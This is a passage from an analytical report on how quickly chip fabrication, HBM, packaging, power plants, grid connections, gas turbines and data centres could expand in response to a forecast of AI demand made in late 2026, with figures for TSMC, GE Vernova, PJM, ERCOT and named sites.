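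Epoch AI has published three figures for packaging in 2025, which differ mainly because they cover different periods. The share for the calendar year is about 87%. The introduction to the explorer gives 80–85%, which describes the months after TSMC's expansion. A separate Epoch data page gives "over 90%", which compares 2025 chips with packaging capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, because chips are packaged about eight weeks before shipment.

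Capacity was growing so quickly that moving the window back two months noticeably changes the four designers' share. The earlier window contains 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Calendar 2025 contains about 640,000, judging by Epoch's estimate that Nvidia's 377,000 were 59% of the total. If the four designers used 87% of 640,000, they used about 557,000 wafers, which is 92% of the midpoint of the earlier window. The match is only approximate because the two calculations also treat unsold stock differently. Similar timing choices help explain why Epoch's figures for logic in 2025 range from 10% to 12%.

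### Supply in late 2026

In January 2026 Wei named TSMC's wafers as the bottleneck, but by July packaging had become a serious constraint again. He said it was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing packaging process, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Wafers, packaging and memory are all close to their limits, so a modest expansion of one is enough to make another the bottleneck.

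TSMC is expanding in Taiwan and abroad, but reports of its October call disagree about the number of projects. In a Chinese transcript from 张, *台积电法说会*, Wei counts nearly 20 factories under construction, although the accompanying article refers to nearly 25 projects. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, also reports nearly 20, while 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* reports nearly 25. Wei's breakdown of 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years fits the lower number better. Neither count is a good guide to output in 2027, because both mix wafer and packaging plants at different stages.

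The dates are more useful:

| Project | Volume production | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm factory, Tainan | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Second Arizona factory, 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Installing tools |
| Further 3 nm factory, Tainan | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Second factory in Japan, 3 nm | 2028 | On schedule |
| A14 process | 2028 | Trial production due in 2027 |

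Output increases gradually after volume production starts, so each of these dates comes well before full output. If the Arizona factory finished its first wafers in September 2027, the accelerators made from them would ship around December. Moving its date from "the second half of 2027" to the third quarter therefore matters mainly for 2028. TSMC also expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which may free some 3 nm capacity for AI as phone chips move to 2 nm.

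TSMC's packaging capacity has grown faster than its other capacity. According to estimates Epoch collected, it rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and was expected to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. The DIGITIMES reporter Chen has since estimated 200,000 or more for 2027.

Memory makers have less new capacity coming soon. SK Hynix began building the first factory at its Yongin site in South Korea in February 2025 and planned to finish it in May 2027. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory to be running by the end of 2028, and supply from New York to begin in 2030. Samsung was planning to open a fifth line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. The companies may have changed these dates since, but a memory plant that opens in mid-2027 still has to qualify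 its product and increase production, so it will add little HBM before 2028. This fits Epoch's view that the shortage will last through 2027.

Fast growth is not necessarily a response to forecasts. TSMC's 3 nm revenue rose by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, before any of the factories in the table had opened, if wafers made up a steady share of its sales. Higher prices and an unusually weak first quarter explain part of the rise. Much of the rest probably came from tools that TSMC had ordered earlier and lines that it had converted. A forecast published in the spring of 2026 could hardly have caused that growth, even if it predicted it.

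### Ways to add output, from fastest to slowest

| Method | Time to first extra output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better yields and productivity | Weeks to months | Usually a gain of a few percent |
| Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm | Probably under a year | Reduces 5 nm output |
| Adding packaging lines | About a year | Useless without wafers and memory |
| Filling a finished building with tools | About a year and a half | Few such buildings exist |
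| Building a new factory | Two to three years in Taiwan, over four so far in Arizona | Needs one or two more years for full output |

TSMC relies on the first method for most of what it can still add in 2026 and 2027. Wei mentioned gains of 1% or 2% from using AI in its factories. Improving yields can add more when a product is new. Epoch puts the yield of advanced logic dies at 50–85%, and raising it from 70% to 75% would give 7% more good dies from the same wafers. Those extra dies don't help if memory is the binding limit. A better packaging yield would still help because fewer failed packages would waste less memory, but the most mature version of CoWoS already succeeds 95–99% of the time.

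Converting a line avoids construction and much of the wait for tools, since most of the tools are already installed in a working clean room. I treat "under a year" as a rough estimate, based on TSMC's use of conversion as a short-term measure. The gain for AI is smaller than the gain in 3 nm wafers, because Nvidia's current Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family and converting a line that makes them reduces their supply.

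For packaging, Chen's estimate of seven to nine months covers only the delivery of machines. Installing and qualifying them and moving the first chips through the line brings the total to about a year, if TSMC has the floor space. It can find some in old buildings. In April it said it would wind down two factories that use smaller wafers and give the space to leading-edge work.

### What is nearly fixed at one, two and four years

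Consider three forecasts published in December 2026, for the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

Within one year, the world can barely raise its output of leading-edge wafers and HBM, which limits the number of AI accelerators. Suppose committed capacity will deliver the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects, but an analyst forecasts 20% more and investors try to fill the whole gap. If 10% of their investment were working in time, which is generous given Wei's "almost none" for the same year and "a little" for the next, it would add about half a million accelerators, or 2%. That is much smaller than the 16% difference between the two forecasts of AI server shipments for 2027. An analyst forecasting one year ahead can therefore largely ignore her own influence on the outcome. Packaging capacity is a partial exception, because machines ordered now could be running by the last months of the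 year.

Packaging capacity can change by the end of 2028, because TSMC has time to order, install and ramp up new lines twice, and its customers could move some work to Intel. Wafer output will still depend mostly on buildings that already exist or are under construction, and on EUV machines already on order. A forecast can lead chipmakers to install tools in those buildings sooner, but a factory that TSMC first decides on in 2027 would start production in 2029 or 2030. HBM is in between, because memory makers can convert lines from ordinary memory to HBM within two years, but their total memory output depends on plants they have already begun building. A forecast of AI chip output in 2028 can therefore change its own outcome moderately if packaging or HBM is the binding limit, and much less if logic is.

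Few capacity totals are fixed four years ahead. A factory in Taiwan that TSMC approves in early 2027 could be well into its ramp-up by the end of 2030, equipped with ASML's additional machines. Four years also leaves plenty of time for a pessimistic forecast to reduce investment. Wei declined to give a schedule for the extra $100 billion that TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona, saying it would depend on the market and customers' demand.

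Two narrower forecasts for 2030 are still hard to raise, namely which manufacturing processes will be available in volume and how many leading-edge wafers the United States will make. A new process takes five to seven years. If TSMC's new American factories take as long as its first two, one it announces in 2027 won't begin production until 2031 or later, so US output in 2030 depends mostly on the projects TSMC has already started there.

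## Power plants and their connection to the grid

AI chips need electricity as soon as they arrive, and by late 2026 a shortage of power was already holding back North American data centres. At the end of 2025, developers had asked to connect 2,061 GW of new plants to the American grid, about one and a half times the capacity of all the plants now operating there. Most of these projects will never be completed. A forecast of high demand could therefore add power within a year or two if it led developers to finish some plants they would otherwise have dropped, but plants that developers first propose because of the forecast will usually take five years or more.

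### From a site to a working plant

A developer first looks for land that is near a transmission line and has good sun, good wind or access to a gas pipeline, then sends a connection request to the grid operator. In much of the United States, the operator is one of seven regional organisations, such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, or ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. Elsewhere it is usually the local utility.

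Electricity spreads along every available path through the grid, so a new power plant can overload a line 100 kilometres away. As Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains, grid operators therefore require a series of studies before construction to find out what new equipment the grid would need and who should pay for it. The interconnection queue is the list of projects going through this process.

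The studies lead to an interconnection agreement, a contract between the developer and the owner of the transmission lines. After they sign it, the developer builds the plant while the transmission owner builds the upgrades. Once both are ready and the tests succeed, the plant starts commercial operation.

A developer can do much of the other work during the studies. She needs permits, agreements with landowners, a buyer for the power, equipment and finance, and none of these has to wait for the grid operator. But lenders rarely release the bulk of the money before she has a connection agreement, so heavy construction usually comes after it. A rough rule for the whole project is

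start of operation = latest of (permits, grid connection, equipment) + final installation and testing

Suppose a plant's permits take two years, its equipment three and its grid connection four and a half, all starting at the same time, and the final work then takes six months. The plant starts after five years. If the manufacturer delivered the equipment two years sooner, the plant would still start after five years. If the connection took only two years, the plant would start after three and a half, because the equipment would then take the longest.

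### How many queued projects reach operation

Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, collects data on grid connection queues every year with the data company Interconnection.fyi. The July 2026 edition, summarised by the American Public Power Association, covers the seven regional markets and 50 other areas, which together have about 98% of the country's installed generation. Active connection requests peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and fell by 10% during 2025.

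Of all the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, the lab found that 13% was running by the end of 2025. Developers had withdrawn 75%, and the other 12% was undecided, so the share that eventually runs will be between 13% and 25%. Projects from after 2020 are too recent to judge.

In the regions with available data, the median successful power plant project in 2025 needed well over three years to get from connection request to signed agreement, and more than five to reach operation. Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) reports that the median time in the queue rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025.

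Developers of about a quarter of the capacity in the queue, 536 GW, already have a draft or signed agreement. The amounts in the last column follow from Berkeley Lab's percentages:

| Type | In the queue, end of 2025 | Change during 2025 | With a draft or signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% | 32%, or about 247 GW |
| Batteries and other storage | 749 GW | −16% | 22%, or about 165 GW |
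| Gas | 253 GW | +86% | 18%, or about 46 GW |
| Wind | 220 GW | −19% | 33%, or about 73 GW |

Developers have historically withdrawn more than 40% of projects even after signing. At that rate, at most about 320 GW of the 536 GW would be built. An American solar farm produces on average about a quarter of its rated power, so the 247 GW of solar would supply about as much energy as 60 GW of plants running constantly at full power. Batteries only store energy generated by other plants. Data centres that run around the clock would therefore get much less than 536 GW from these projects.

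### Order 2023 and the shorter waits of 2026

Seel (2025) points out in *Queued Up*, a talk on the same data, that grid operators inherited a process designed in 2003 for a system with fewer and larger plants. Operators generally studied connection requests one at a time, in order of arrival, which worked badly once thousands of solar, wind and battery projects applied.

Suppose six developers each apply to connect a plant of the same size near a line that has room for three. The fourth plant needs a $90 million upgrade, and its developer has to pay for all of it, so she withdraws. The operator then has to repeat the study for the fifth plant, which needs the same upgrade. Its developer gets the same bill and also withdraws, and the sixth has to wait for another study.

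In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, approved Order 2023 to change this. Operators must now study projects in clusters and give priority to those that are ready to build. In the example, the operator would study all six plants together and charge each developer $15 million. If one withdrew, the others would owe $18 million each, so one withdrawal can still lead to others, but more slowly. The order also set firmer deadlines for the studies and added readiness requirements, deposits and withdrawal penalties (S&P Global, 2026), which discourage speculative requests.

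Waits have since shortened. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those that began in 2025. Projects that withdrew had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024.

Order 2023 could have shortened only the later part of the 4.8-year wait. A typical plant in that group joined the queue in 2021, two years before FERC approved the order and about three years before it took effect in most regions.

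The faster withdrawals are better evidence that it works, because they show that developers find out sooner when a project isn't viable. One large group of withdrawals makes the improvement look smaller than it was. In May, PJM removed 353 projects that had applied in 2022 and 2023 and hadn't moved to its new process. All had waited at least 28 months, so the median wait for the other 966 withdrawals must have been below 21 months.

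Better procedures explain only part of the queue's shrinkage. Developers withdrew more than 700 GW in 2025, mostly in the second half. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes this partly to that summer's tax law, which ended tax credits for renewable energy sooner than developers had expected, and partly to very large clusters in the Midwest and the central plains that had reached decision points. In California, where queue reform and stricter rules forced projects to prove their status, S&P Global found that the queue fell from 363 GW to 182 GW in three years. Battery capacity in the queue there fell from 146 GW to 43 GW.

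Interconnection.fyi put the total at 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW for the same month, probably because it tracks a somewhat different set of projects. The gap between the two series is larger than the change over the half-year, so an analyst following the trend should use only one of them.

The full effect of Order 2023 will take years to appear. PJM closed applications for the first cluster of its reformed process only in April 2026. If developers in that cluster need three years from then to build and connect, their plants will start in 2029 at the earliest. The evaluation for Advanced Energy United, a business association, found that delays after the interconnection agreement also persist and are hard to see from outside, because transmission owners publish little about the progress of grid upgrades.

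Three regional operators (PJM, MISO in the Midwest and SPP in the central plains) have set up temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential to reliability. So far these have mainly helped gas and other fuel-burning plants, though gas developers save time only if they can also get turbines.

### The gas turbine shortage

US gas projects in the queue to connect to the grid grew from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi. But developers planned to bring only 6.3 GW of new gas plants into operation in all of 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that rate, building everything in the queue would take about 48 years.

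The turbine is the hardest part to get. A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and sends the hot gas through rows of spinning blades. In the most efficient models, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades, which survive because of special alloys, coatings and cooling channels. An energy consultant told Fortune that only a few companies can make such machines. The largest are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

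GE Vernova reports its firm gas turbine orders together with its slot reservations, which are paid claims on a future place in its production schedule. The total rose from 55 GW to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), then to 83 GW by the end of that year and 100 GW by March 2026 (Levin, 2026, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*). By July it was 116 GW, of which 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were reservations.

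GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, far less than its backlog of 116 GW. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company planned to reach a yearly rate of 20 GW in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The backlog equals 5.8 years of production at 20 GW a year, 4.8 years at 24 GW and 3.9 years at 30 GW.

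These figures are not quite exact, because GE Vernova's output will rise while it works through the list. If it makes 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it would have made 111 GW by the end of 2030 and would finish the 116 GW in early 2031.

However, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was already more than halfway to full contracts for 2031. On the schedule above, existing contracts would fill only a sixth of that year's production. If output instead stays at 24 GW a year from 2028 on, they would fill 14 GW of it, or 58%. His remark therefore fits the 24 GW plan better than the 30 GW plan. Jaffe also cites an analyst who expects the company to carry out the larger expansion only if future orders become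 firm.

Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW of gas turbines and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 fiscal year. At that rate, the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, though the company puts the wait for a turbine at about three. The wait is shorter because some customers want later delivery, which leaves gaps in earlier years. In June the company had no free slots until its 2028 fiscal year, and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Including reservations, it expected commitments of 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

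Jaffe gives two figures for Mitsubishi's backlog, 32 GW and 35 GW, up from 23 GW in 2025. The company aims to double its 2024 capacity but says it won't immediately seek twice as many orders. Together the three manufacturers had a backlog of about 220 GW in the summer of 2026, not counting the reservations at Siemens Energy.

Demand has kept growing since then. In early November GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by year-end, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). It also expected its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Siemens Energy ended its fiscal year with a record order book, as Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports.

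Gas turbine manufacturers can expand faster than chipmakers because they need few new buildings. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing factories by mid-2026 and planned to have about 400 by the end of the year. In December 2025 it was dividing its expansion to 24 GW between plants in France and South Carolina, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. But these expansions still take two to four years from plan to output, and manufacturers that had too much capacity for much of the past decade have good reason to be careful about adding more.

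Manufacturers' own forecasts need careful reading for the same reason. In June, Siemens Energy raised its estimate of yearly additions worldwide from 90–100 GW to 110–120 GW "for the coming years". GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together were on course to produce about 36 GW a year. Unless all other manufacturers combined can soon produce twice as much as these two, the new estimate is a better guide to demand than to deliveries.

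Data centres can still get turbines that other customers would have bought. Siemens Energy's chief executive said that many other buyers had postponed their decisions as capacity went to data centres and the United States. Forecasts of AI demand may therefore affect who gets turbines years before they affect how many are built.

### Build times by type of plant

Once a solar developer has permits and a grid connection, construction takes about 12 to 18 months, because crews repeat the same simple work across a field. Batteries arrive in containers and usually take less than a year to install. In 2017 Tesla completed a 100 MW battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the connection agreement.

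A simple gas plant, with only a gas turbine, takes one to two years to build. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, takes about three. It produces more electricity from the same fuel but needs a boiler, cooling and far more pipework. For either type, the developer can prepare the site while waiting for the gas turbine, so only the last part of construction adds to the total time.

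Nuclear plants take the longest to build. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a site permit in 2006. Builders poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in 2013, and it began commercial operation ten years later, in 2023. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but only a few are in good enough condition. In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2028. In 2025 it moved the target up to 2027 because the grid connection was going faster than expected.

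Long transmission lines can take as long to complete as nuclear reactors, mostly because of the time spent before construction starts. Developers proposed the SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. Construction began in 2023 and took only a small part of the total time. The line crosses hundreds of kilometres of federal, state and private land, and its developers needed permission for every stretch.

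Almost every large plant also needs a transformer to raise its output to the voltage of the transmission line. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, largely by hand, from a special steel that few mills produce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that power plants use. With a 144-week wait, a developer who orders one in December 2026 would receive it in September 2029, so a solar farm that takes a year to build can wait almost three years for its transformer.

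Manufacturers are adding transformer capacity, and their plans give an idea of the delay between investment and sales. Prolec GE, which GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to buy outright, has been expanding factories in the United States and Mexico. According to the investor call summary in StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Prolec's investment would peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028. A forecast that led Prolec to spend more now would probably have little effect on deliveries before 2028.

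### Physical and institutional delays

China's pace of construction shows how much of this time the work itself requires. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 49 GW. These figures somewhat overstate China's lead, because its total includes rooftop panels and its power system is more than twice as large. Relative to electricity use, China still added about four times as much capacity.

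The difference in construction time is small, since American crews can also build a solar farm in about a year. Chinese developers gain most of their advantage before construction starts. National and provincial planners decide on power plants and transmission lines together, and state-owned grid companies build the lines, which landowners and local opponents have fewer ways to stop. Between January 2016 and September 2019, State Grid built and started up a line of about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang to Anhui. The developers of SunZia, a line about a quarter as long, spent 17 years getting to the start of construction.

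The evidence on reactors is more mixed. China built the first AP1000, the American design also used at Vogtle, at Sanmen on its east coast. It took more than nine years, from the start of construction in April 2009 to commercial operation in September 2018, only about a year less than Vogtle's Unit 3. Much of the delay at Vogtle therefore probably came from building a new and complicated design for the first time, and no change in permitting would have avoided that. China schedules about five years for later reactors of this family. Repetition seems to save several years, but only after a country has built the slower early reactors.

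Building in China does not avoid the shortage of gas turbines, because the most advanced ones come from the same few manufacturers. But China relies much more on coal, and Chinese companies make the boilers and steam turbines for coal plants in large numbers. China's fast construction also has drawbacks, as planners have sometimes built plants before the grid could use their output, and residents have had little say in where power lines go.

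FERC's rules, including Order 2023, don't cover most of the Texas grid. Its operator, ERCOT, still signed connection agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025. ERCOT generally connects plants without waiting for distant upgrades, and orders them to reduce output when lines are full. Developers get on the grid sooner, but risk not always being able to sell their power.

Legislators and regulators can remove an institutional delay by changing the rules, unlike a shortage of turbine blades, but the change takes time. FERC approved Order 2023 in July 2023, and nearly three years later PJM was still collecting applications for its first cluster. Even if an alarming forecast led Congress to reform permitting tomorrow, the reform would probably do little for power supply before 2029.

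### When a forecast could add power

The dates below are the approximate earliest for a forecast published in December 2026. They combine the waits above with typical construction times, and individual projects will differ by a year or more.

| Route | Earliest extra power | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the closure of old plants | Weeks to months | Decisions by owners and regulators |
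| Solar or batteries with an agreement and a transformer | Late 2027 to 2028 | Construction |
| Solar or batteries with an agreement but no transformer | Late 2029 to 2030 | Transformer delivery |
| Solar or batteries with a new connection request | About 2031, sooner in Texas | Studies and grid upgrades |
| Gas plant with a new turbine order | 2030 to 2032 | Turbines and grid connection |
| New reactor or long transmission line | Second half of the 2030s | Permits and construction |

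The quickest way to add power is to keep existing plants running. In May 2025, eight days before a coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. Such orders can take effect within days and keep a few gigawatts on the grid, but only while there are plants about to retire.

Unfinished projects that already have agreements could add much more capacity. If developers would normally drop 40% of the 536 GW, about 214 GW would go unbuilt. Suppose an optimistic forecast made electricity buyers willing to sign longer contracts at higher prices, and this saved a tenth of that capacity. It would eventually add about 21 GW of rated capacity without any new requests. The tenth is only an illustration. Many developers give up because of upgrade costs, a failed permit or local opposition, and higher expected demand helps only with upgrade costs.

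The wait for a gas turbine is now about as long as the wait for a grid connection. A turbine ordered today might arrive around the end of 2029 from Siemens Energy, or in 2031 or later from GE Vernova. At the recent median, a connection request made today would take until about the end of 2031. Shortening only one of these waits by two years would therefore speed up a typical new project by much less than two years.

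Pessimistic forecasts could affect the supply of gas turbines sooner than optimistic ones. In July, more than half of GE Vernova's 116 GW of orders and reservations were reservations, which customers still have to turn into firm orders. If a forecast of weak AI demand led many customers to give up their reservations, the company could cancel its planned expansion to 30 GW, and turbine output in 2030 would be lower even if demand had recovered by then.

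## Building data centres and getting power to them

Builders can often get a large AI data centre running in one to two years, but most new power plants take longer, so the opening date often depends on when the site gets electricity. A company can shorten the wait by installing its own generators or agreeing to use less power at peak times, so a forecast can change what happens at one site within months. Total national data centre capacity takes longer to change, because all sites compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians.

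### From empty land to a gigawatt

The developer first secures land, permits and a supply of power. Crews level the ground, put up the shell and install transformers, switchgear, backup power and cooling. Technicians then install, connect and test the servers. Large campuses open one building at a time, so the first may be in use for training models before construction of the last begins.

Epoch AI dates these steps from satellite images, permits and company announcements. It assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if the images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt.

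| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Land, permits and a power agreement | Months to several years |
| Start of construction to first operation | Under two years |
| Finished roof to first operation (part of the stage above) | About 150 days |
| Start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |

The one-year figure in the last row was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis. The other dates are approximate too. Some companies call a site operational when it draws power, and others when its chips start running. Epoch also often has to estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment, and those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

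Builders are also getting faster. SynMax, which sells data on construction sites, found that the median time to come online fell by five months in 2025. But construction times only show how fast a company can move once it has money, land and a plan for power. They leave out the wait before work begins and the projects that never reached construction.

### Colossus and Abilene

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The company says it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there after 122 days and 200,000 after another 92.

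The factory already had walls, a roof and a grid connection, but the connection could supply only about 8 MW. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and doubling that to cover the rest of the data centre gives about 140 MW for 100,000 chips. xAI made up most of the difference with gas turbines on trailers. It also installed large Tesla batteries to smooth the site's power demand, which swings sharply because thousands of chips training one model start and pause together. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's power, did not approve 150 MW for the site until November 2024, months after the first chips had started work.

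Residents objected to the exhaust fumes and to xAI's use of turbines without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines by spring 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The county health department issued a permit for 15 of them that July.

The developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 on empty land in Abilene, Texas, for a campus that OpenAI now uses. The plan grew to eight buildings and 1.2 GW. At first the grid could supply about 200 MW, enough for the first two buildings, so Crusoe also planned a gas plant of about 360 MW on the site. The first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, a year after construction began.

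Epoch AI expected the Abilene campus to reach 1 GW in July 2026, according to its hub. Its *AI energy use* reports that 0.3 GW was operating in April. The campus will probably rely more on the grid and on Texan wind power later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Colossus needed about 280 MW for its 200,000 chips, and xAI had them running in seven months. Crusoe took up to 22 months to get a similar amount of power into use at Abilene. The comparison favours xAI, because its seven months began with a finished building and Crusoe was working on six more buildings at the same time. Still, most of xAI's advantage came from using an empty factory of the right size and a fleet of mobile turbines, and other companies can do the same only while such factories and turbines are available.

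### How a large user gets connected

A data centre developer usually applies to the local utility for power. The utility's engineers check whether its lines and transformers could carry the extra demand on the hottest and coldest days, even if one of them failed. If not, they design upgrades. The developer then signs a contract, often with a deposit and a minimum monthly payment, and the utility builds a substation and whatever else the site needs. The utility can supply power in steps as the buildings open.

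Power plants and data centres connect to the grid by different routes for legal reasons, which Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*. FERC has authority over the interstate grid, including the connection of power plants. The states regulate retail sales and have long treated data centres as retail customers, like factories. A power plant developer therefore joins a regional queue with published rules, while a data centre developer deals with the utility that serves the site. PJM (2025) told FERC that any central process would have to include these utilities, because they own the equipment and know it best.

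A new data centre needs room on the lines, as a new power plant does, but it also needs enough power plants to supply it when everyone else's demand peaks. If either is missing, the utility can delay the connection or connect the site on condition that it uses less power during those peaks.

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take a year or two if a substation has spare capacity, and much longer if the utility must build new high-voltage lines. In 2024 Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that new sites above 100 MW might wait up to seven years.

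### The rules in late 2026

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users, which FERC describes as those needing more than 20 MW. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to either justify their existing rules for users of 50 MW or more or propose new ones. These operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Wilson and Li report that FERC wants studies completed in 60 to 90 days, larger financial commitments as a project advances, and cheaper or faster service for users who accept interruptions.

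The operators had 60 days to respond, but PJM asked for a pause while it consulted its members (FERC, 2026, August order). The operators filed their proposals on 16 November, almost five months after the original order. Patel (2026) counts five sets of reforms in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. PJM wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to approve these plans, and even a 60-day study would not shorten the time it takes to build a substation.

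Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes how FERC settled the terms in June of three new PJM services for data centres beside power plants. One lets a data centre start on interruptible power while the transmission owner finishes the grid upgrades. Without it, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the data centre would probably have to wait for all the upgrades. If the building took 18 months and the upgrades four years, the data centre could open two and a half years sooner.

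PJM also wanted to be able to cut supply to new large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. The plan would have covered users that started after 1 June 2027 (POWER Magazine). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Earlier, PJM's independent market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could hold off large users until there was enough capacity for them. FERC denied that too (RTO Insider).

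The third proposal, an emergency purchase of power supplies, shows how quickly a revised forecast can change a plan. PJM meant to start taking offers on 30 September but delayed after FERC approved only part of the scheme (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Local utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. By early November, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The lower forecasts may have removed up to 91% of the planned purchase before PJM had bought anything.

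In June, Texas regulators approved a process for studying large users' requests to connect to the grid in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that requests then totalled 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres. By August they had reached an estimated 474 GW, more than five times the state grid's peak demand in 2023, though many requests are speculative or duplicates.

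Texas Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data centre in the interconnection queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covers more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and ERCOT aimed to complete it by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

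During the audit, the Texas utility commission made its permanent rules easier on developers. In September it dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave them longer to start drawing power, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The state was connecting fewer new data centres at the time, though a developer who read only the rules would have expected a shorter wait.

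### Ways around the wait

Buyers wait several years for the largest gas turbines, but a data centre can use smaller machines. Some turbines are derived from aircraft engines and fit on a trailer. Developers can also install rows of reciprocating engines, which produce up to about 20 MW each. These work like a ship's diesel engine but usually burn gas at data centres. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. Their largest American maker, Bloom Energy, has offered to deliver 50 MW in 90 days.

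Electricity from these machines usually costs more than electricity from a large plant, partly because a site without a grid connection needs spares. A data centre that needs 100 MW from 10 MW engines might install 13, so that it can keep running with one under repair and two broken down. Batteries can carry a site through short peaks and smooth its demand, but they don't generate electricity.

A site can also combine its own generation with a limited grid connection. The Midwestern grid operator MISO planned a fast track for power plants that supply a large user on site and send nothing to the wider grid (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). These plants need a simpler study because they add no flow to the lines.

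Developers can also save building time by installing ready-made modules. Crusoe makes modules the size of a shipping container, each with about a megawatt of servers, power equipment and cooling. They can be in place within three months, according to *The Race for the Warm Shell*. A company short of power at one site can also spread a training run over several. Each site processes part of the data and calculates how the model should change, and the sites combine their results before the next step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, though Epoch still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

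### How much room flexible users could find

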